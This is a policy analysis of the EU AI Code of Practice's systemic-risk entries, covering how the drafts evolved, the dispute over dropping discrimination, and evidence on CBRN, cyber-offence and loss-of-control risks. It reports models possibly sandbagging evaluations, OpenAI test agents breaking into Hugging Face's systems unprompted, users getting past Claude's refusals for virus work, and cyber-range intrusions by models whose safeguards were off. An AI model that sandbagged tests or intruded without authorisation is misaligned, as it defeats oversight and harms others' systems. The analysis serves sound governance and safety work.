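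The drafters renamed the loss-of-control entry "loss of human oversight" in December and restored the original name in March because commenters found it clearer. The more important change was that the entry described in increasing detail how control might be lost. The November entry was a single line about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. The December version added evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive", and the March version added resistance to changes in a model's goals, along with self-replication and self-improvement. The March version also listed technical failures, intentional modifications and attempts to bypass safeguards as possible causes. A person who deliberately removed a model's safeguards could therefore cause a loss of control, even though the entry is mainly about the model's own behaviour.

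The entry on manipulation changed the most. In November, it included disinformation, misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". This would have been very hard to test, since a model might oversimplify a subject for millions of readers without anyone intending to influence them. In December, the drafters limited the entry to harmful manipulation on a large scale, with election interference as an example. In March, they shifted the focus to individuals, defining the risk as a model distorting people's behaviour so that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

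In the March draft, the entry included high-stakes decision-makers and large-scale fraud for the first time. A model that could manipulate a finance minister or a military commander might harm a whole country by deceiving one person. The entry no longer mentioned elections, although the draft listed risks to democratic processes among the other types for potential consideration. The draft also included a guide under which the risk exists unless the provider can rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a system built on its model could use manipulative or deceptive techniques, a standard that few providers of a fluent chatbot could have met.

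The July wording restored the wider public as a target by covering both large populations and powerful decision-makers. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so a campaign that convinced millions of people of a falsehood could fall within the entry before anyone acted on it.

### Whether the list belonged in the Code at all

While the drafters were revising the list, the AI Office questioned whether the Code was the right place for it. In an information box in the December draft, the AI Office acknowledged that Article 56 and Recital 116 assign the identification of systemic risks to the Code. But it pointed out that systemic risk is a fundamental concept in the Act and has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that haven't signed the Code. It concluded that some of the selection considerations and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI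 Office guidelines".

The concern was reasonable, because binding duties depend on the term and it is odd to define it in a code that companies join voluntarily. If the Commission had put the four risks in its guidelines, they would have become part of its stated interpretation of Article 55 for all providers, whether or not they signed the code. The guidelines would not have been binding, but a company that left out cyber offence would have had to argue against the Commission's view of the law. However, the Commission would have taken over a task that the Act gives to codes of practice, and providers and civil society might have had fewer opportunities to influence the result.

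In the end, the list stayed in the Code, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines mainly settle which models and providers the rules cover.

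## Why did discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks leave the required list?

The drafters removed discrimination from the required list in March 2025 because they decided to keep only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Large developers had asked for its removal on the same grounds. Civil society groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this misread the law, and the final text of July 2025 partly met their demands.

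Discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk that ever had its own entry on the required list. The drafters moved it to a second list, but the protests that spring were about that whole list, including privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material.

### Proven harms and theoretical ones

The argument began in December 2024, while discrimination was still on the list. CDT Europe, CDT's organisation in Brussels, complained that the first draft listed cyber-attacks and weapons first and discrimination last, and that it defined discrimination narrowly. It expected companies to concentrate on the risks the Code named. It also saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models made such attacks much more dangerous than existing technology already did. For bias, it could cite published research, including an audit of race and gender bias in GPT's hiring decisions.

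CDT Europe wanted the entry to cover more than "large-scale" or illegal discrimination. A model that mistreated every member of a minority of 20,000 people might not count as large-scale, although the right against discrimination exists to protect such groups. CDT Europe also asked for new entries on child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and privacy and mass surveillance.

The AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, so the disagreement was partly about numbers that nobody had. Counting only the people affected, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that harms ten million has the same expected harm as the certain mistreatment of 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to 100 people. CDT Europe thought the drafters were guessing at the probability. In the final chapter, the drafters responded by invoking the precautionary principle for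 systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

But CDT Europe did not want every harm on the list. It warned that broad entries on persuasion and disinformation could threaten free expression, since every political campaign tries to persuade people. So when the drafters dropped disinformation from the manipulation entry in December, it was not entirely a loss for civil society.

### What large developers asked for

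Between the December and March drafts, a group of unnamed model providers sent the drafters a paper marked confidential, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is now in the German parliament's lobby register. The providers asked the drafters to remove "large-scale discrimination", arguing that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities and that it depends heavily on how someone deploys the model, which makes it hard to measure in the model itself.

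The second reason has some force. Suppose a model ranks job applicants fairly when an employer asks it to compare qualifications, but unfairly when the employer asks who would "fit the team". The developer may never see either request, while the company that sells the recruitment software can test both.

Discrimination left the required list, as the developers wanted, but that does not prove they caused the change. According to the developers' own paper, the chairs had already raised the removal as an open question on the feedback form. The drafters also refused some of the developers' other requests. The developers wanted outside assessment of systemic risks to be optional, but the March draft strengthened the requirement for it, as CDT acknowledged.

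### "Never the intention"

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Fortune (2025) published their letter in full. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament. The others included Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, and current and former members of parliament from the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and green groups.

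They wrote that optional assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "was never the intention" of the political agreement. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. Either it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission designates it on the basis of its size, impact and reach.
2. Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess and mitigate any systemic risks it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights.
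3. As under the Digital Services Act, the risks of a designated model are significant by their nature, so there is no need for a further test that narrows them down.
4. The draft nevertheless applies the capability test a second time, to decide which risks the provider must assess. It therefore confuses the test for classifying a model with the risks that a classified model presents.

A vehicle law might similarly require annual inspections only for lorries above a certain weight, but the inspector would check the brakes and lights as well as any dangers caused by the lorry's weight.

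The argument is weakest at the second step. The negotiators quote the five protected interests from Article 3(65) but leave out its opening words, which tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. If those words limit which risks are systemic, the second capability test comes from the Act and the drafters only applied it. The first step is stronger, because a model designated for its reach might have few risks to assess under the drafters' test.

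The signatories' account of what they meant also carries limited legal weight, since a court would interpret the text that the legislators adopted. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives their account some historical support, reporting that the legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which covers bias, discrimination and privacy. Caroli knows the Act's history first-hand because she helped write it as a parliamentary adviser, but she worked for Benifei for ten years, so she is not an independent witness.

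The negotiators also argued that a code of practice cannot rewrite essential rules that only legislators may set. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

### What the critics expected to happen

A few days later, a group of organisations and academics sent Virkkunen a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*. The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-speech organisation Article 19 and The Future Society, which works on AI governance. They feared that leaving a risk out at the first step would remove it from every later one. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. If a European company building on the model asked for information about bias, the provider could answer that it had not selected that risk.

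The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also objected to making the assessment of these risks optional. CDT went further and argued that the draft discouraged companies from assessing them, because providers were to select an additional risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

CDT also gave the most detailed answer to the drafters' claim that other laws were better suited to the omitted risks. A general chatbot might, for example, give worse career advice to people who write in a minority dialect. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not help them if the chatbot fell outside the high-risk categories. Even if it fell inside, the company behind it would have to manage only the risks it could reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, and the bias might lie in a model it had bought from someone else.

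The other laws leave similar gaps. The Digital Services Act would require providers to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they also ran a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies, does not require such an assessment. Data protection law matters for privacy, but CDT pointed out that how it applies to AI models in practice was still under discussion.

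CDT also draws an argument from the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be strange if a company had to report a harm after it happened but had no duty to look for it beforehand. A defender of the draft could reply that reporting a known incident takes far less work than searching for every possible one, but the reporting duty suggests that legislators expected these models to cause such harm.

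CDT also argued on the drafters' own terms, citing research on prejudice against African-American English. The research found that larger models can understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good example of a harm that grows with scale, but one result about an American dialect is not enough to show how bias develops in general.

Privacy may have a better claim to a place on the required list. CDT Europe's December comments cited studies showing that larger models memorise much more of their training data, including personal data. If so, at least part of the privacy risk grows with model size, and the drafters' test would not obviously exclude it.

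### The case for the shorter list

In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter gave a legal reason for drafting it with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, an assumption they said they had "clearly and repeatedly" shared with the AI Office and the public. In their view, the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They therefore wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

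On this view, the choice of risks is tied to the small number of companies covered. The Act reserves its most expensive duties for a handful of providers because their models can do things that other models cannot, but other models can also give biased answers. A model just below the threshold with the same bias and the same number of users would cause the same harm, yet its provider would have none of these duties. It is hard to see why the law would treat the two companies differently because of that harm.

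The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that also signed the joint letter, in effect replied to this. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared these models to car engines, which authorities regulate directly instead of certifying each vehicle built around them. If thousands of products run on a few models, it is efficient to look for a shared defect in the models. This is a good argument for testing models for bias, but it depends on how widely companies use them, so it persuades only people who already accept that wide use can create a systemic risk.

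The comparison works best where only the developer can fix the problem. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that often only model providers can check and clean their training data. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large set of images, only because it was open. A company that buys access to a finished model cannot remove such material from the training data, so the developers' argument about deployment fails here. Their argument about capabilities is harder to dismiss, because a model does not need to be among the most advanced to reproduce abusive images.

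The drafters also wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to the joint letter's account of their explainer on the March draft. However, the letter's signatories found that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse. A list based on existing practice therefore omits risks that companies have so far chosen to ignore. Marcus similarly described the draft as more of a "useful compliance tool" than a way to raise safety standards.

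The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March, also stated in its preamble that the absence of a specific measure did not free providers from their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider therefore could not treat the list as a complete statement of its legal duties, although it would probably spend its testing budget first on the four risks that the Code named.

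### The objection that four risks were already too many

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, instead objected to most of the risks on the list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the March draft, it accepted only cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure and reduce. It thought that the evidence on biological weapons did not show an immediate danger and that "harmful manipulation" had no clear definition. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

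Hugging Face was mainly concerned about small and open developers. It argued that a large company can run private tests loosely related to a vague risk and present the results as proof of diligence, but a small team that relies on shared, published methods cannot do the same without scientific consensus on what to test. It proposed moving the three required risks other than cyber offence to the second list, at least until the next review in two years.

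These were judgements about the models of early 2025, and new models can change the evidence behind them. Hugging Face had better grounds for doubting that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. It argued that small teams were increasingly building systems that matched the best. By July, the chairs were also worried that the compute threshold would soon cover too many models.

Hugging Face and CDT Europe both complained that the list gave too much weight to poorly evidenced risks. CDT Europe wanted to add discrimination and privacy, for which it considered the evidence strong, while Hugging Face mainly wanted to reduce what small developers had to do. If the drafters had required strong evidence for inclusion, they would have had good reason to keep discrimination and might have had to remove loss of control.

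### Did political pressure decide the matter?

Many critics believed that pressure to shrink the Code had played a part. The signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to cut it back so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described a workshop where one participant spoke of needing to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is unclear whether the participant was one of the drafters.

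Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, which concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. According to Kroet, the groups complained that civil society organisations, publishers and small companies were mostly limited in workshops to voting for questions and comments with emojis. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not show which changes the companies obtained.

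The US government's best-known intervention came too late to explain the removal, because the March 2025 draft had already dropped discrimination when the US mission to the EU sent a letter to the Commission and several European governments in April. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the letter opposed adopting the Code in its current form. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), said the letter also called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the entire AI Act unless it dealt with American concerns. The letter was not public, and Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source for these details. Neither report mentions discrimination or the list of risks.

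Earlier pressure could have contributed. In February, US Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Kroet reported that Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the same month that Meta would not sign the code. Benifei told Fortune that he saw US pressure behind the weaker draft, but thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

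Twelve European digital trade associations also criticised the March draft, despite its shorter list, calling it "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. As far as Agence Europe reports, their complaint was about reporting obligations.

The best-documented influence is therefore the paper in which developers requested this exact change before it happened. But the legal argument was serious, and the drafters might have adopted it without any pressure.

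### What the July text conceded

After meeting AI Office experts in March, Benifei told Fortune that he expected improvements, and the July text contains some. When signatories list possible risks, they must now draw on examples in the Code that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Considering these risks is no longer optional, which addresses one of the main complaints in the joint letter.

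The AI Office also gained a way to draw attention to a neglected risk. Signatories must take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel publishes or sends to them. If the AI Office published evidence that a type of model discriminated against disabled applicants, a signatory with a similar model would have to consider that evidence when compiling its list of risks.

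The July wording of the manipulation entry mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The entry would cover a campaign that used personal targeting to deceive millions of voters from an ethnic minority, but not a model that gave the same people worse credit scores, because credit scoring involves no attempt to influence their beliefs or behaviour.

The drafters did not change their position on the central point. Discrimination has no entry of its own in the required list, and a risk outside that list still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators had called this second capability test a confusion, but the July text lists it among the "essential characteristics" and treats a model's reach as only a "contributing" one.

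Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had used DeepSeek's R1 to show what was wrong with the March draft. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model fell below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it, for instance because of its number of users. The researchers argued that DeepSeek could then sign the Code and ignore the model's reported bias. Under the July text, DeepSeek would have to list bias as a possible risk and analyse it. But if it concluded that less advanced models were just as biased, it could decide that the risk was not systemic and stop there.

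In their July statement, the chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The same day, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed a simpler text that kept closer to the Act, but warned of difficult risk assessments and a heavy bureaucratic burden (*EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025).

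The negotiators had urged the Commission to reject the Code if their concerns went unanswered, but it did not. Meta refused to sign even after discrimination was dropped from the required list.

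## What do the CBRN and cyber-offence entries cover, and how are those risks assessed?

In March 2025, Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a risk that developers could measure, but doubted that the evidence on biological weapons showed an immediate danger. Researchers have since tested both risks much more thoroughly. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. In biology, models have outscored experts on written tests, but the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found that they gave novices no clear benefit.

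### What the two entries say

The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats covers risks from enabling "attacks or accidents" of these kinds. The cyber-offence entry covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Under both entries, a model can create the risk by significantly lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing "the potential impact achieved".

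The first half concerns who can carry out an attack and the second concerns how much damage an attacker can do, and either is enough on its own.

The two halves of the test are only a minimum. Both entries introduce the test with "This includes", and according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute edition of the chapter, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set. A signatory therefore has to consider other ways its model could enable harm, most obviously accidents. If a laboratory worker causes an accident by following a model's bad advice, the first half does not apply because the worker is not a malicious actor. The second half applies only if the advice made the accident worse than it would otherwise have been.

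The CBRN entry applies the test to every stage from designing a weapon to acquiring, releasing and using it. A model that only helped someone obtain a controlled material could fall within the entry, even if it was weak at chemistry. The cyber entry gives examples such as finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them and scaling up attacks.

Only the cyber entry sets a minimum size of attack, so it would not cover a model that helped someone hack one household's computers, whereas the words of the CBRN entry would cover a model that helped someone poison that household with a nerve agent. The difference matters less in practice because, in cases of doubt, signatories must read both entries in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the Union market.

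The phrase "large-scale sophisticated" makes some cases hard to classify. If a model let thousands of petty criminals send convincing scam emails, the attacks would be large in scale but hardly sophisticated. The entry mentions "attack scaling", so volume clearly matters, but on a strict reading an attack has to be both large-scale and sophisticated.

Neither entry defines "significantly" or names a baseline. Suppose 5 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous task with only the internet, 10 in 100 with a model already on the market, and 11 in 100 with a new model. The new model more than doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only a tenth compared with the existing model. A developer can defend the second comparison because anyone could already use the existing model. But if every developer relied on it, many small increases could add up to a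 large one for which no single release was responsible.

### How providers can test for these risks

The Code largely lets providers choose their tests. Measure 3.2 gives examples, including question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, and also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. Under Appendix 3, testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, for instance by giving it extra tools or training it further. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with limited exceptions.

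The main methods provide different kinds of evidence about the two halves of the test:

| Method | What testers do | Lower barriers to entry | Greater impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Mark the model's answers to questions written by experts | Show that the knowledge is available, but not that a novice could use it | Show expert-level knowledge, but not whether an expert would gain anything from it |
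| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the model with people who do not | The most direct evidence, if novices do realistic tasks | Useful only if the participants already have relevant skills |
| Simulated network attacks | Direct the model to break into an artificial network | Show how much of an attack needs no human skill | Show speed and cost, but not the damage to real, defended networks |
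| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists try to obtain dangerous help and judge its value | Shows that safeguards can fail, but specialists know what to ask | Can reveal help that would be new to an expert, but relies on personal judgement |

Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company cannot simply write a test of it. The Code therefore also mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which would test comparable abilities without using the secrets. A good score on a proxy is weaker evidence than a good score on the real task, because someone has to judge how similar the two are.

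### Biology on a screen

Models do very well on written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Leading models also match or exceed human experts on a harder kind of test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), in which a model uses software tools to work through multi-step biological tasks. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote a routine laboratory protocol that a robot carried out successfully. Such a robot replaces some manual skill, but only for someone who has access to one.

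These scores measure what a model can do by itself. To measure how much models help people, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten had no scientific background, and the other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

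On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. This comparison is less reliable, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them. Many participants evidently did not use the models well, and a more practised user might have gained more. Safeguards did little to stop the participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

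### Biology in the laboratory

One objection to these results is that a person who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

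The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

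Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant, but because only nine people succeeded, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

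The rest of the data suggests that the models helped a little. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

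The trial covers only part of what the CBRN entry describes. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and stocks of materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one procedure or do anything resembling the release of a weapon.

The two studies used largely the same generation of models, so better models cannot explain why the gain was so much larger in on-screen tasks. Manual skill is one likely explanation, but not the only one. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the laboratory trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. It examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

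Rodriguez and colleagues focused on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first appeared. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case 41% is too high for an average novice. But the 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit.

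Another SecureBio article co-written by Mak goes further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial casts some doubt on this, because nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

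For the first half of the CBRN test, the evidence therefore shows that models greatly improve novices' planning and analysis, but not yet that they greatly improve novices' chances of making something dangerous. The laboratory result is also more than a year old, so a signatory that released a new model in December 2026 could not reasonably use it as proof that barriers remain high.

Bad advice from a model hinders a would-be attacker, but it raises the risk of an accident in a well-meaning laboratory that trusts it. An uplift trial counts successes, so it provides almost no evidence about the accidents the entry covers.

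### Trained users and greater impact

According to the research review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a person with some university biology may gain more from a model than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A model that made a specialist's task possible for a good student would lower the barrier to entry, because far more people could attempt it, even if complete beginners still failed.

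The second half of the test mainly concerns users who could already build a weapon. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, says AI amplifies their existing expertise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, adds that experts consider organisations with existing laboratories a more immediate risk than untrained individuals.

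The evidence on this half comes mainly from reports of how people have used models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of them got around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. These cases show that trained people want this kind of help, but not how useful it was to them. Legitimate laboratories also do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so it can be hard to tell from a request what someone intends.

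Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. He expects this could change with models built specifically for biological research. Such a model may fall outside the Code because it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. Its abilities would then matter under the Code mainly when a general-purpose model could use it as a tool.

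Developers need results before a release, and an eight-week laboratory trial takes about twice the 20 business days that the Code treats as a reasonable minimum. Testing planning alone is quicker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection compared its new Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3. Novices used one of the two to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements needed for success in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the trial could not show whether anyone had the skill or materials to carry out the plan, or whether the plan would work.

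Even a well-designed trial can underestimate a model's abilities if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for an apparent dip in the biology results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The Code requires testers to minimise this kind of deception, but they may struggle to prove that they have.

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology, and it does not easily apply to the chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in the entry. The harm from a chemical weapon, for example, depends mainly on how much an attacker can make and deliver. A trial in which novices produced a tiny laboratory sample would not measure that.

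### Attacks on simulated networks

For cyber offence, testers can let a model attempt a whole attack, because a simulated network contains nothing to harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

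AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed. AISI noted that large gains do not always require a new model release. A signatory therefore cannot rely indefinitely on one assessment made when the model first went on sale.

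The Last Ones was a weakly defended network, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a much harder range with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

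The two successful models had to do their own research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the model's time as just over five hours, perhaps because that figure comes from a single fast run.

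Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also let the models start closer to protected systems than intended, although they had no login details. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. It was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services.

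Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. They also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

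OpenAI had already assigned GPT-6 Astra to the Critical cyber level of its own safety framework in September 2026. Although this is the company's own judgement, the range results make it easier to believe.

### What the cyber results show about each half

The results are strong evidence that these models lower barriers to entry, because the models did the skilled work themselves after receiving only an objective. A person with little technical knowledge who had such a model without its safeguards could attempt attacks that once required an expert. They would still need to obtain an unrestricted model, gain a first foothold in a network and avoid detection. Access to an unrestricted model depends on the provider, so the Code requires providers to stress-test their safeguards as well as test the model's abilities.

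The evidence on greater impact is weaker. The low cost suggests that attackers could scale up easily. At $168 for each success, attacking 100 similar networks would cost about $16,800 if every attempt succeeded. But each test involved one small network, so it showed sophistication but not large scale. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker. To test that, researchers would have to compare experienced hackers with and without a model, ideally against a network with active defenders.

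Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is relevant to the probability of harm, but it reveals little about capability, because safeguards or a lack of determined attackers could also explain why no catastrophe occurred. In early December, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These attacks do not settle how capable the models are either, because the label "AI-assisted" does not show how much the AI contributed.

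A test in which someone orders a model to attack fits the cyber entry well. If a model attacked a real system without authorisation, the case might also involve loss of control.

### When models outgrow the tests

Signatories must define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. This is hard when a model passes the hardest available test every time. If a company had defined its top cyber tier as breaking into a hardened network without help, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have reached it. The company would then have needed a higher tier, such as doing the same against an active security team, and a test for it. The Zero Energy test took five months to design and build.

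AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. In biology, Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials for its more capable models. Until better tests exist, companies should keep a large safety margin for cyber offence, because the models' abilities have clearly exceeded the hardest cyber range.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The cyber results show that such estimates can easily be wrong. In April 2026, the best model completed a weakly defended cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models solved a hardened range in every completed run. This progress surprised even the institute that had built both ranges.

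## What does the loss-of-control entry cover, and what evidence bears on it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had ordered an attack. AI agents are models that plan and carry out long tasks with tools such as code and web access. The Code covers an intrusion like this mainly under loss of control, the entry on what a model does of its own accord. The intrusion is the best public evidence on that entry so far. It shows that a leading developer failed to direct its agents for weeks, but it shows much less about whether people could lose control on a scale that would threaten society.

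### A state of affairs with no minimum size

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the entry covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. The word "reliably" means that a partial loss also counts, because people cannot reliably direct a model that follows instructions only nine times out of ten.

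The loss-of-control entry describes a condition that could arise without anyone intending harm. The entries on weapons and cyber-attacks instead cover risks from "enabling" an attack, so a provider has to imagine people with a harmful purpose and ask how much the model would help them. The loss-of-control entry also does not specify victims or an amount of damage. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned threats to public safety and the realisation of other systemic risks as possible results, but the drafters left both out of the final text.

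Read literally, the entry therefore covers some trivial failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave staff steep discounts when they asked. A later version of the shop, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish. People could not reliably direct Claude, but nobody would call this a systemic risk. The Act's requirement of a significant impact on the Union market guides the reading of doubtful cases. It excludes the shop's failures, but it is unclear whether it also excludes an agent that damages one large company.

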